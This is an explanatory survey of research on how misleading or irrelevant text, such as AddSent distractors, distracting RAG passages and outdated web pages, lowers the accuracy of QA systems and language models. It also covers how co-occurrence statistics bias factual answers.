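Putting all the facts in the prompt removes the need to remember them, but small models can still struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Standard models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), got about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The strongest current models are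 far larger and train on much more text, so these scores don't apply to them.

A single model may also use both routes. Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, analyzed the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and found circuits that work through the middle step alongside others that go directly to the answer. Which route dominates may differ from one question to the next.

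In ordinary use, language models can write out their steps, which avoids much of this difficulty. But the written steps don't always reflect what caused the model's answer, so they are weaker evidence of chaining than the support graph on which TableILP bases its answer.

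## What happens when the misleading words are in the text the system reads?

A misleading passage can do more harm than a misleading answer option because it can supply both a wrong answer and apparent evidence for it, as the sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV did. Jia and Liang developed a largely automatic way to produce such sentences for SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer in SQuAD is a phrase from the paragraph.

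### AddSent and AddAny

They called the method AddSent. It has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

1. Change the question's meaning. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a wrong answer of the same type as the right one. The program has a stock answer for each of 26 types, and the one it uses here is "Central Park".
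3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. This gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have other workers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The finished sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. It shares most of its words with the question but is about a different network and a different market, so the right answer stays the same. If several versions remain after the fourth step, AddSent tests them all on the system and keeps the most damaging one. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random.

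AddAny starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time, without trying to form a grammatical sentence. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the system's expected score most. The result is gibberish made largely of words from the question.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. With AddSent, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They ran AddAny on only four of the systems, whose average fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the search could use only common words, instead of also drawing on words from the question, those four averaged 46.1.

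A fair distractor shouldn't fool people, and these mostly didn't. With AddOneSent, people's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while the sixteen systems' scores fell by about 29 points on average. With AddSent, people's score fell further, to 79.5, but much of that drop occurred because AddSent keeps the worst of several results, so a person who answers a question five times and slips once is marked wrong. This selection also makes the systems look somewhat worse, so AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison.

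When the four main systems changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The systems also failed more often on long questions. Changing one word of a long question leaves many others in place, so the added sentence still closely resembles the question.

AddAny lowers scores more than AddSent does, but it is weaker evidence about systems in general because its search fits the words to one system. The words it found for one version of a system called Match-LSTM cut that version's score to 7.6, but the other three systems still scored between 54 and 61 on the same text. AddSent's sentences lowered the scores of all four systems, whichever one the program had used to choose them.

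### Training against the distractors

An obvious remedy is to train a system on paragraphs that contain distractors. Jia and Liang did this with BiDAF, using the raw sentences from the first three steps of AddSent. They then tested it on ordinary questions, on AddSent, and on an altered version of AddSent. The altered version put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different stock answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean.

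| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained system did well on the first two tests, but the third suggests that it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar wrong answers. It had replaced one shortcut with another that worked only when the distractors appeared in the same place and used the same names.

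Later work on how such systems learn helps to explain this. Shinoda and colleagues studied three shortcuts for finding an answer in a passage:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: if the question asks for a person, say, and the passage names only one, choose that person.

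AddSent interferes with the last two. The sentence it adds repeats the question's words, and the stock answer in that sentence gives the passage a second phrase of the right type.

Shinoda and colleagues compared these shortcuts the same way they compared the two for multiple-choice questions. Both BERT and RoBERTa did best on the questions that can be solved only by using position. A rule based on a sentence's position therefore seems especially easy to learn, which fits what happened to the retrained BiDAF.

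They also measured how many counterexamples it takes to stop BERT from relying on a shortcut. For the position shortcut, about 70% of the training questions had to have answers outside the first sentence before BERT did as well on those questions as on ones answered in the first sentence. For word matching and type matching, almost every mixture they tried left BERT better at the questions the shortcut solves. Changing the training mixture may therefore not be enough to remove these shortcuts. However, a question that repeats the passage's wording is probably easier for any reader, so equal scores may be too strict a standard.

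### From reading systems to language models

Large language models might not need the shortcuts that the small systems of 2017 used. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, tested this by having GPT-4 edit passages to mislead other models. The passages came from SQuAD and from NewsQA, a similar collection based on news articles.

GPT-4 first wrote a sentence that answered a slightly different question, as AddSent does, and sometimes expanded it. The sentence went at the start or end of the passage. To weaken the link between the question and the right answer, GPT-4 then put extra words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and reworded the surrounding text to share fewer words with the question. At most steps, the researchers generated several versions and kept the one that most misled GPT-3.5. They checked the results by hand and released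 490 of the 600 questions as ShortcutQA.

On the SQuAD questions, editing the passages reduced the share of GPT-3.5's responses that contained the right answer from 83.4% to 42.9%. The edits were chosen to mislead that model, so its result overstates the general effect. The share fell from 86.2% to 72.0% for PaLM 2, a Google model, and from about 96% to 75.7% for GPT-4, on passages GPT-4 had edited itself.

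About half of GPT-4's loss seems to come from edits aimed at known shortcuts, and the other half from longer and reworded text. As a control, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the same passages without regard to the question and rephrase the sentence containing the answer. These edits alone lowered its score to 85.8%.

Irrelevant text can also cause errors in arithmetic, where no sentence in the problem states the answer. In 2023 Shi and colleagues made a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to school problems. According to a summary in *GSM-SEM* (2026), these sentences significantly reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Results for later models are mixed. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often made errors on Bangla school problems with one to four irrelevant details. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which used the hardest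 GSM-IC distractors, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini did not get worse as they reasoned for longer. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) traced the errors in Llama-3.3-70B to a band of layers where the model selects the operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between words) in that band corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads chosen at random from other layers.

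### Measuring how distracting a passage is

In all these tests, someone added the distractor on purpose, but retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds them unintentionally. A search system fetches passages related to the user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt, and some of them usually don't contain the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage misleads a model. They give the model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The passage's distracting effect is

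DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

which is the probability that the model answers when it should abstain. A value near 0 means that the model almost certainly recognises the passage as useless.

One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. An irrelevant passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films had a distracting effect of 0.34 on Falcon-3-3B, a small open model. A second passage, which said it was a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, had a distracting effect of 1.00. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer.

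The measure takes little compute, because the model only has to process the prompt once. But a passage can score high without being distracting, because a model that can answer the question without the passage may do so instead of abstaining as instructed. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for the same question about equally, so the measure still ranks them correctly. The reply is less convincing when they compare passages from different questions, as they do when they call a passage "hard" if its score is above 0.8 and "weak" if it is below 0.2.

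They therefore also tested whether hard distractors lower accuracy more than weak ones. They gave seven models the gold passage, which is known to contain the right answer, either alone or with a distractor. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. The smallest models, with three billion parameters, lost the most. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, although it still had the passage with the right answer. A weak distractor lowered its accuracy by only one point.

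Passages ranked in largely the same order of distraction across models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly a property of the passage. However, its strength could differ greatly between models. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 on two of the small models and only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Why better search can find worse distractors

A typical search system for RAG works in two stages. The retriever represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each top result to put the results in a better order.

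Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher an irrelevant passage ranked in these results, the more distracting it was on average. Reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting.

This happens because search systems and language models both favour text closely related to the question. An irrelevant passage reaches the top only if it closely resembles an answer, and a passage that misleads the reranker will often mislead the language model too. The IR solver had a simple form of this problem when it scored a sentence about clocks above one about the longest day.

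But a distractor needs more than a related topic to be strong. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor, and the kind that only discussed a related topic was the least distracting. The most distracting kind stated a wrong answer tentatively, with wording such as "may have been". Strong distractors apparently need to both resemble the question and contain a phrase that could answer it, as AddSent's distractors do.

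Reranking also moves relevant passages up, so none of this shows that it is harmful overall. The risk is greatest when the search finds no relevant passage and the top of the list contains only passages that look relevant but aren't.

### What training on hard distractors gains and costs

Amiraz and colleagues also tried training as a remedy, using 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the questions came with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half with five distracting ones. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from the same collection:

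| Training | Accuracy without a relevant passage | Accuracy with a relevant passage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Reranked search results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training on hard distractors gave the best overall score, but nearly all of the gain came from questions without a relevant passage. On questions with one, the model scored 3.4 points lower than after training on ordinary results. On PopQA, a collection that supplied no training questions, this drop was 3.9 points, enough to cancel the overall gain. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B benefited more consistently, improving overall on all four collections by up to 7.6 points over the better of the two comparison models.

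Without a relevant passage, the model can answer correctly only from memory, so the training seems to have taught it partly to rely on its memory over the passages. That is useful for trivia but may be harmful for questions about a company's internal documents, which the model has no memory of. If the passages don't contain the answer to such a question, the model should say that it can't find it.

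### Reasoning models

The models in these RAG experiments date from 2024 and answered without much deliberation. Newer models can reason at length before answering, which might give them a chance to notice that a passage doesn't fit. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on eleven benchmarks with and without distractors. The hardest distractors were passages that a language model had written for each question, designed to look relevant without helping. On three benchmarks of questions about supplied documents, two of the strongest models scored as follows:

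| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, clean | With hard distractor | GPT-OSS-120B, clean | With hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 65.6 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 37.6 |
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 33.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini lost about 50 points on two of the benchmarks and almost nothing on SealQA, where GPT-OSS lost the most. One model's weak points did not predict the other's, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model resists distractors.

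The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It is a relative drop in the harmonic mean of the model's eleven scores, which depends heavily on the lowest score, and the model's score on one customer-service task fell to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the same results give a drop of about 45%.

With distractors present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer, though longer reasoning may partly be a sign of a harder question. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a search function and a calculator. The tools raised scores on questions without distractors but lowered them when distractors were present. The researchers suggest that models with tools rely too heavily on the tools' output and carry early mistakes into later steps.

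Training had mixed results here too. With hard distractors, ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised it to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the helpful information while reasoning raised it to 33.4.

### True but off-target, or false

A distractor can be false, or it can be true but off-target, meaning that it is about something else. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two types using 959 multiple-choice questions. Some ask for a state's minimum wage on a certain date. The off-target passage correctly gives the wage for a different date, and the false passage gives that same figure for the date in the question, so both support the same wrong option.

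The researchers tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, on questions that each model could answer from memory. These are the average rates at which the models switched to the wrong option:

| Passages supplied | Off-target passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the gold passage, which comes first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
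| With the gold passage, which comes second | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The 75.4% isn't clearly a fault. People use RAG so that a model will follow documents rather than its own memory, which may be outdated, and a false passage on the right subject contains no sign that it is false. Putting the false passage first made the error nearly ten times as common, which is harder to defend because the two passages contradict each other in the same way in either order.

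Each off-target passage openly stated its date, place or subject, so the models could have told from the text that it didn't fit the question. When given only such a passage, OLMo-2-13B chose the wrong option 73% of the time, and the other five models averaged about 21%. When asked separately whether an off-target passage applied to the question, the models correctly said that it didn't in only 62% of cases. In about a fifth of those cases, they still chose the passage's answer when it was the only passage they were given.

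When the models had only off-target passages, telling them to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain cut errors from 29.3% to 15.1%. Abstentions rose from 12% to 78%, as instructed, and right answers fell from 57% to 7%. But the models also became too cautious when they had only the gold passage, and their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

### Search agents and changing facts

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks to models that run their own web searches. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%. These scores probably understate everyday performance, because 64 of the questions came from SealQA, whose creators revised each question until leading models repeatedly failed it.

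To find out why a model failed, the researchers first checked whether its search had found the necessary information. They then asked the question again with only the gold pages. If the model still failed, it had misread the evidence. If it succeeded, they restored the other pages, and if it then failed, those pages had distracted it.

GPT-5.4 had trouble using the evidence in 88.9% of its failures, and the search went wrong in 27.8%, with some failures involving both. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem, ahead of misreading. These percentages are rough because they correspond to only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. Hu and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which reasoning models did as well with irrelevant passages mixed in as with the gold passages alone. They attribute the difference to questions whose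 answers keep changing, because a search then returns several versions of the same fact.

For a more controlled test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of pages. One question asked who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An outdated page had two people tied on four wins, and an off-target page answered the narrower question of which artist has the most wins. The researchers also put new dates on old pages and fabricated pages by changing the names in gold pages. The total number of distractors stayed roughly the same.

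| Pages supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gold only | 70.8% |
| Gold and outdated | 64.6% |
| Gold, outdated and off-target | 55.6% |
| The same kinds plus redated and fabricated, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did the least harm, perhaps because a model can often find the right answer just by relying on the newest page. Hu and colleagues found that this shortcut works on nearly all the questions in two earlier benchmarks, so those benchmarks make the task look easier than it is.

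Off-target pages did more harm here than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where off-target passages had almost no effect once the gold passage was present. Each of those off-target passages was a single statement with an explicit date or place. On a real web page, the detail that makes the page irrelevant may be several paragraphs away from the sentence that looks like an answer.

The model also relied heavily on dates and sources. Swapping the web domains of gold and misleading pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, even though the text stayed the same. A careful person would use these clues too, and might have little other evidence when a fabricated page differs from a genuine one only in a name. But anyone who publishes a misleading page can choose its date and try to make its address look respectable.

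Having a model judge each page's relevance and reliability before it answered helped against the worst pages. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when web addresses were shown, and from 34.0% to 43.1% when they were hidden. When the only distractors were outdated or off-target pages, this step lowered the score by two or three points, or three or four questions.

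## Do language models prefer answers that often appear with the question's words?

Language models prefer answers that often appear with the question's words to some extent. A model can choose a wrong answer because of an association learned in training, even when the prompt contains no misleading text. How often this happens is harder to establish. When a fact's words often appear together, the training data probably also states the fact many times, so high accuracy on such facts may simply come from that repetition.

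### Why next-word training teaches co-occurrence

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. When the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", training makes "Paris" more probable at that point. The model could do this by learning which city is the capital, or just by making "Paris" more probable whenever "France" and "capital" have appeared nearby. Both work equally well on this sentence. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that the association is easier to learn. Once the model predicts the training text well, it gains little by learning the fact itself.

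A language model still differs from a PMI solver. "The teacher of Aristotle was" and "Aristotle was the teacher of" contain the same words, so a PMI solver would give Plato about the same score for both prompts, and likewise Alexander. A language model uses all the preceding words in order, so it can answer "Plato" to the first and "Alexander" to the second. Unlike PMI, it also doesn't divide by how common each answer is, so common words have an advantage.

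Word counts predict some of what language models do. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares OLMo2, a family of open models, with two simple models built from OLMo2's training text. One counts runs of neighbouring words, and the other counts words that appear in the same sentence. When choosing a verb tense for a given year, OLMo2 behaved more like both of these models than like random baselines.

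### Toronto or Ottawa?

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example of a model whose training text mentions Canada with Toronto 246 times and with Ottawa only 19 times. If the model relied heavily on co-occurrence, it would complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto".

For the actual test, the researchers used LAMA, a collection of facts covering 41 relations. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. The four main models ranged from GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, to GPT-J, with 6 billion. All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 GB of text, so the researchers could count co-occurrences in the training data itself. To save computation, they counted a pair whenever both words appeared in the same document, however far apart.

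The models were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mentioned the subject. For each question, a simple rule took all the objects that LAMA lists for that relation and chose the one that co-occurred most with the subject. The rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when choosing from the same list. A program could therefore get most of this test right while ignoring everything about the relation except the type of answer it needs, though the equal scores don't show that GPT-J was using the rule.

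In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died. The table groups the errors by how often the right answer appeared in documents about the subject.

| Average share of the subject's documents containing the right answer | Average share containing GPT-J's wrong answer | Errors in which the wrong answer co-occurred more |
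|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

The rise in the last column is partly arithmetic, because no word can co-occur more often than one that is in every document, and almost any familiar word will co-occur more often than one that is in 1% of them. The middle column is better evidence of a bias, because GPT-J's wrong answers were strongly associated with the subject even when the right answer was rare.

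But some of those wrong answers are common everywhere. GPT-J gave London instead of Detroit as Tim Mitchell's birthplace, and London appears in documents about many people. Kang and Choi's error counts don't correct for this, so they don't show whether such errors come from an association with the subject or a general preference for well-known places.

Larger models were more accurate, and fine-tuning (further training, here on 70% of the facts) also improved accuracy, but rare pairings remained harder than common ones. This was true even of GPT-4, although the researchers had to use the Pile as a stand-in for its unknown training data. Fine-tuned models had more trouble with rare pairings even when those pairings were in their fine-tuning data.

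### Practice or bias?

A simpler explanation for these results is that models learn best what appears most often in their training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that a model's recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve. Recall is poor for small models and rare topics, improves as the model or the topic's share of the training data grows, and then levels off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models without including misleading associations as a factor.

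Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted co-occurrences more carefully. They labelled the people, places and other things mentioned in each Wikipedia passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the passages. Accuracy tracked the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked the number mentioning either one, or views of their Wikipedia pages. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages mentioning both, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

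This fits either explanation, because a passage that mentions both France and Paris may well state or imply that Paris is the capital. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by word association alone. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model accepted a false answer less readily when that answer often appeared with France, whereas a simple preference for associated words should have had the opposite effect. The model may have learned enough about how the two places are related to resist the false statement.

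To separate practice from bias, an experiment has to vary one while controlling for the other. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, did this partly by keeping the subject and changing the relation, for instance from "X worked for Y" to "X acquired Y". A model that ignores the relation will tend to give the same answer to both. They then compared the object that co-occurred most often with each subject to the next most common one, after matching for the size of the counts.

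Being the top co-occurring object raised the chance that the model would predict that object by about 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 points for the larger version of BERT. These averages include ordinary questions, for which the most associated object is often right, so they don't measure only bias towards wrong answers. They also depend on the researchers having accounted for everything that affects both the co-occurrence counts and the predictions, an assumption the researchers say they can't test.

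### Errors about facts the model knows

Another way to rule out ignorance is to ask a model about the relevant facts separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Each question gives a description that fits both people, then a fact that rules one out. As an illustration, they describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Einstein or Fermi. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity suggests Einstein.

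The researchers also asked each model about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. The first and last columns of figures give results with low or no extended reasoning.

| Model | Errors | Errors with more reasoning | Share of errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% |
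| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% |

In more than half of each model's errors, the model could give the relevant facts when asked directly. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate isn't comparable with the others.) When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and in most settings there were no errors. The models therefore had trouble retrieving the facts from memory and using them, rather than comparing two people.

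Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a model in which a prompt activates two paths, one to the right answer and one to the shortcut. If π is how often each path occurred in training, then roughly

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≥ π(shortcut) / π(right)

A model would therefore strongly favor a shortcut that is ten times as common as the other path. But this result is based on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't make either path more plausible, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact.

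The researchers had no access to the training data, so they couldn't show directly that associations caused the errors. They tested whether the models preferred famous names and found the reverse. Claude chose the wrong scientist 17.4% of the time when that person was the more famous of the two, and 34.2% of the time otherwise. They suggest that narrower associations cause the errors, such as one between a scientist and a prize. Limited training on obscure scientists could also contribute. All the models made fewer errors when at least one of the scientists was very famous, so a model may be able to answer a direct question about an obscure person but fail to use the same fact in a comparison.

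### Stating a fact and implying it

Zhang, Li and Wu used two kinds of text to teach models the same invented facts about the capitals of imaginary countries and the animals their cities were famous for. The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The referencing text, as they call it, only implied each fact. With real names, a referencing passage would read roughly: "London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green."

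To predict the last word of that passage, a model has to connect France with Paris and then Paris with green. It can't rely on co-occurrence with France alone, because all three colours appear with France.

The researchers tested what the models had learned by adding "not" to sentences. A model that has learned the fact should give "Paris" a much lower probability after "The capital city of France is not" than after the same words without "not". After training on narrative text, the models gave the right city about the same probability in both cases, although they gave it a higher probability than other cities. After training on referencing text, they distinguished the two sentences.

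The difference also affected how well the models could use the facts. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Task | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for this animal?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect question (which city's animal runs faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
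| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A test with only direct questions would not have shown any of the difference. Using a larger model didn't help either. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 42.5% on multiple choice after narrative training and 100% after referencing training.

Zhang and colleagues then located the new knowledge by undoing the changes from training one layer at a time. After narrative training, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After referencing training, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that the models store co-occurrence in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

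This suggested a way to get the model to learn the facts. The researchers trained a model on narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier state, and trained it on the same text again. Resetting those layers removed most of the co-occurrence knowledge, so learning the facts could again improve the model's predictions. For Llama 3 8B, the multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and the score for combining two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start didn't have this effect, apparently because the model then stored the co-occurrences there.

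The gains were smaller with real facts. On multi-hop questions about recent changes to Wikipedia, the reset raised the score from 61.3% to 66.2%, while referencing text raised it to 74.6%. Some of the advantage of referencing text may come from practice, because each passage makes the model use a fact as well as store it. The experiments also only added new facts to trained models, so they don't show how a model stores what it learns in its original training.

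### Confident errors

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and other attributes, and trained small models on texts about half of them. They used the same number of texts for each person but varied how often a surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

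As the association grew stronger, the models more often gave the surname's usual attribute for people they had never seen. They also said "I don't know" about these people less often, even after training to do so. Accuracy on people from the training data fell too, almost entirely because the models more often said "I don't know" about them. The models mostly used the association to guess facts they didn't know, and it seldom led them to replace a known fact with a wrong one.

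Errors of this kind are hard to catch by checking a model's confidence. Suppose 99% of people with a certain surname were born in one country. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that country with near certainty for any stranger with the surname, including the 1% born elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, no fixed confidence threshold separates such guesses from memorised facts.

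They looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured the association between the question and a model's answer by counting Wikipedia articles:

*J* = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

The models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when *J* was higher. That isn't a fault in itself, since the associated answer may be right. The stronger evidence is that methods for telling wrong answers from right ones did worse as *J* rose in the two smaller models. Most of these methods were barely better than chance on the most strongly associated answers.

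In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The ACM's overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785, about eight times the Academy's 0.0099. Adve's name had almost no overlap with either society, at 0.0006 for the ACM and 0.0002 for the Academy. The model may have relied on the association with her profession because it had little information about her. One example isn't enough to tell whether it had also learned the right answer.

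### Answers that are common in themselves

A multiple-choice option can be common without being closely associated with the question. Zotos and colleagues give the example of Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. Paris is by far the most common of the three, but Antananarivo is the most strongly associated with a question about African capitals.

Their rule of always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beat guessing by only 0.9 points on one exam. In BEIR, a larger and more general collection of text, right answers weren't consistently more prevalent than wrong ones. The gain also depended on how the wrong options were produced. On a set of school science questions, the rule beat guessing by 9.0 points with the original wrong options and by 13 to 14 points with those generated by three Qwen models, but did about 5 points worse than guessing with those generated by Gemma 4 or GPT-OSS-120B.

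A model that favoured common answers could therefore gain a few points on one version of an exam and lose them on another. Zotos and colleagues didn't test whether language models do this. They asked 106 people which option the general public would be most likely to recognise. People didn't tend to choose the more prevalent options, and in some sets they were slightly less likely to choose them. Exam writers can't, then, rely on their own sense of what is familiar to find this flaw.

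### Attempts to reduce the bias

Kang and Choi removed up to half of the facts from the fine-tuning data, starting with those whose subject and object co-occurred most. Compared with removing facts at random, this helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained but made it somewhat worse on the common ones. It made almost no difference on facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

Other methods don't change the training data. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes deleting a condition from the prompt and checking whether the probabilities of the answers change. If they barely change, a more common condition is probably overriding the deleted one. The method can predict an error before the model answers. A companion technique reduces the common condition's influence by changing how the model picks its words. *The Law of Knowledge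 Overshadowing* (2025) also reports that frequent knowledge tends to suppress rarer knowledge.

Preferences from a model's original training seem especially hard to change. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a version of Olmo 3 that named the monarch all 30 times when asked for a random popular butterfly. Some preferences disappear when researchers ask the question another way. Those that remain are more likely to match the model's top answer before fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning reduced these persistent preferences by 4.5 points and the others by 10.3 points. Changing the prompt reduced the persistent ones by 1.6 points and the others by 5.8. These questions have no single right answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

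Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the truth, so removing its influence altogether would probably do harm. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses it to train models to be more factual, rewarding each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear together in Wikipedia. The method ignores the relation between the subject and object, so by itself it would give "Toronto is the capital of Canada" the same reward as "Toronto is the largest city in Canada".

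## Do language models hold up when the answer options are changed?

In 2019 AI2's exam-taking system, Aristo, scored 91.6% on multiple-choice questions from New York's eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams. The best program had scored 59.3% on eighth-grade questions in 2016. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* attributes most of the improvement to two solvers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. These solvers scored each option together with the question and sentences found by a search. By then AI2 had dropped TableILP from the system because the language models outperformed it.

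### Eight options chosen to fool Aristo

The Aristo team first tested how well a model could do from the options alone, and found that their wording gave little help in finding the correct answer. They trained a new version of the RoBERTa solver without the questions or the retrieved sentences, and it scored 38% across all their exam sets, compared with 25% for guessing. A solver trained in the usual way scored 35% when it received only the options.

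This result doesn't rule out word association. The PMI solver can't compute anything without the question's words, so it would score 25% on the same options-only test. The test detects only clues within the options, not shortcuts that link the options to the question.

In its other test, the team added wrong options to each question, raising the total from four to eight. A program tried many candidates and kept those that led Aristo to answer incorrectly. After the team retrained Aristo on such questions, it scored about 10% lower on average than on the original questions.

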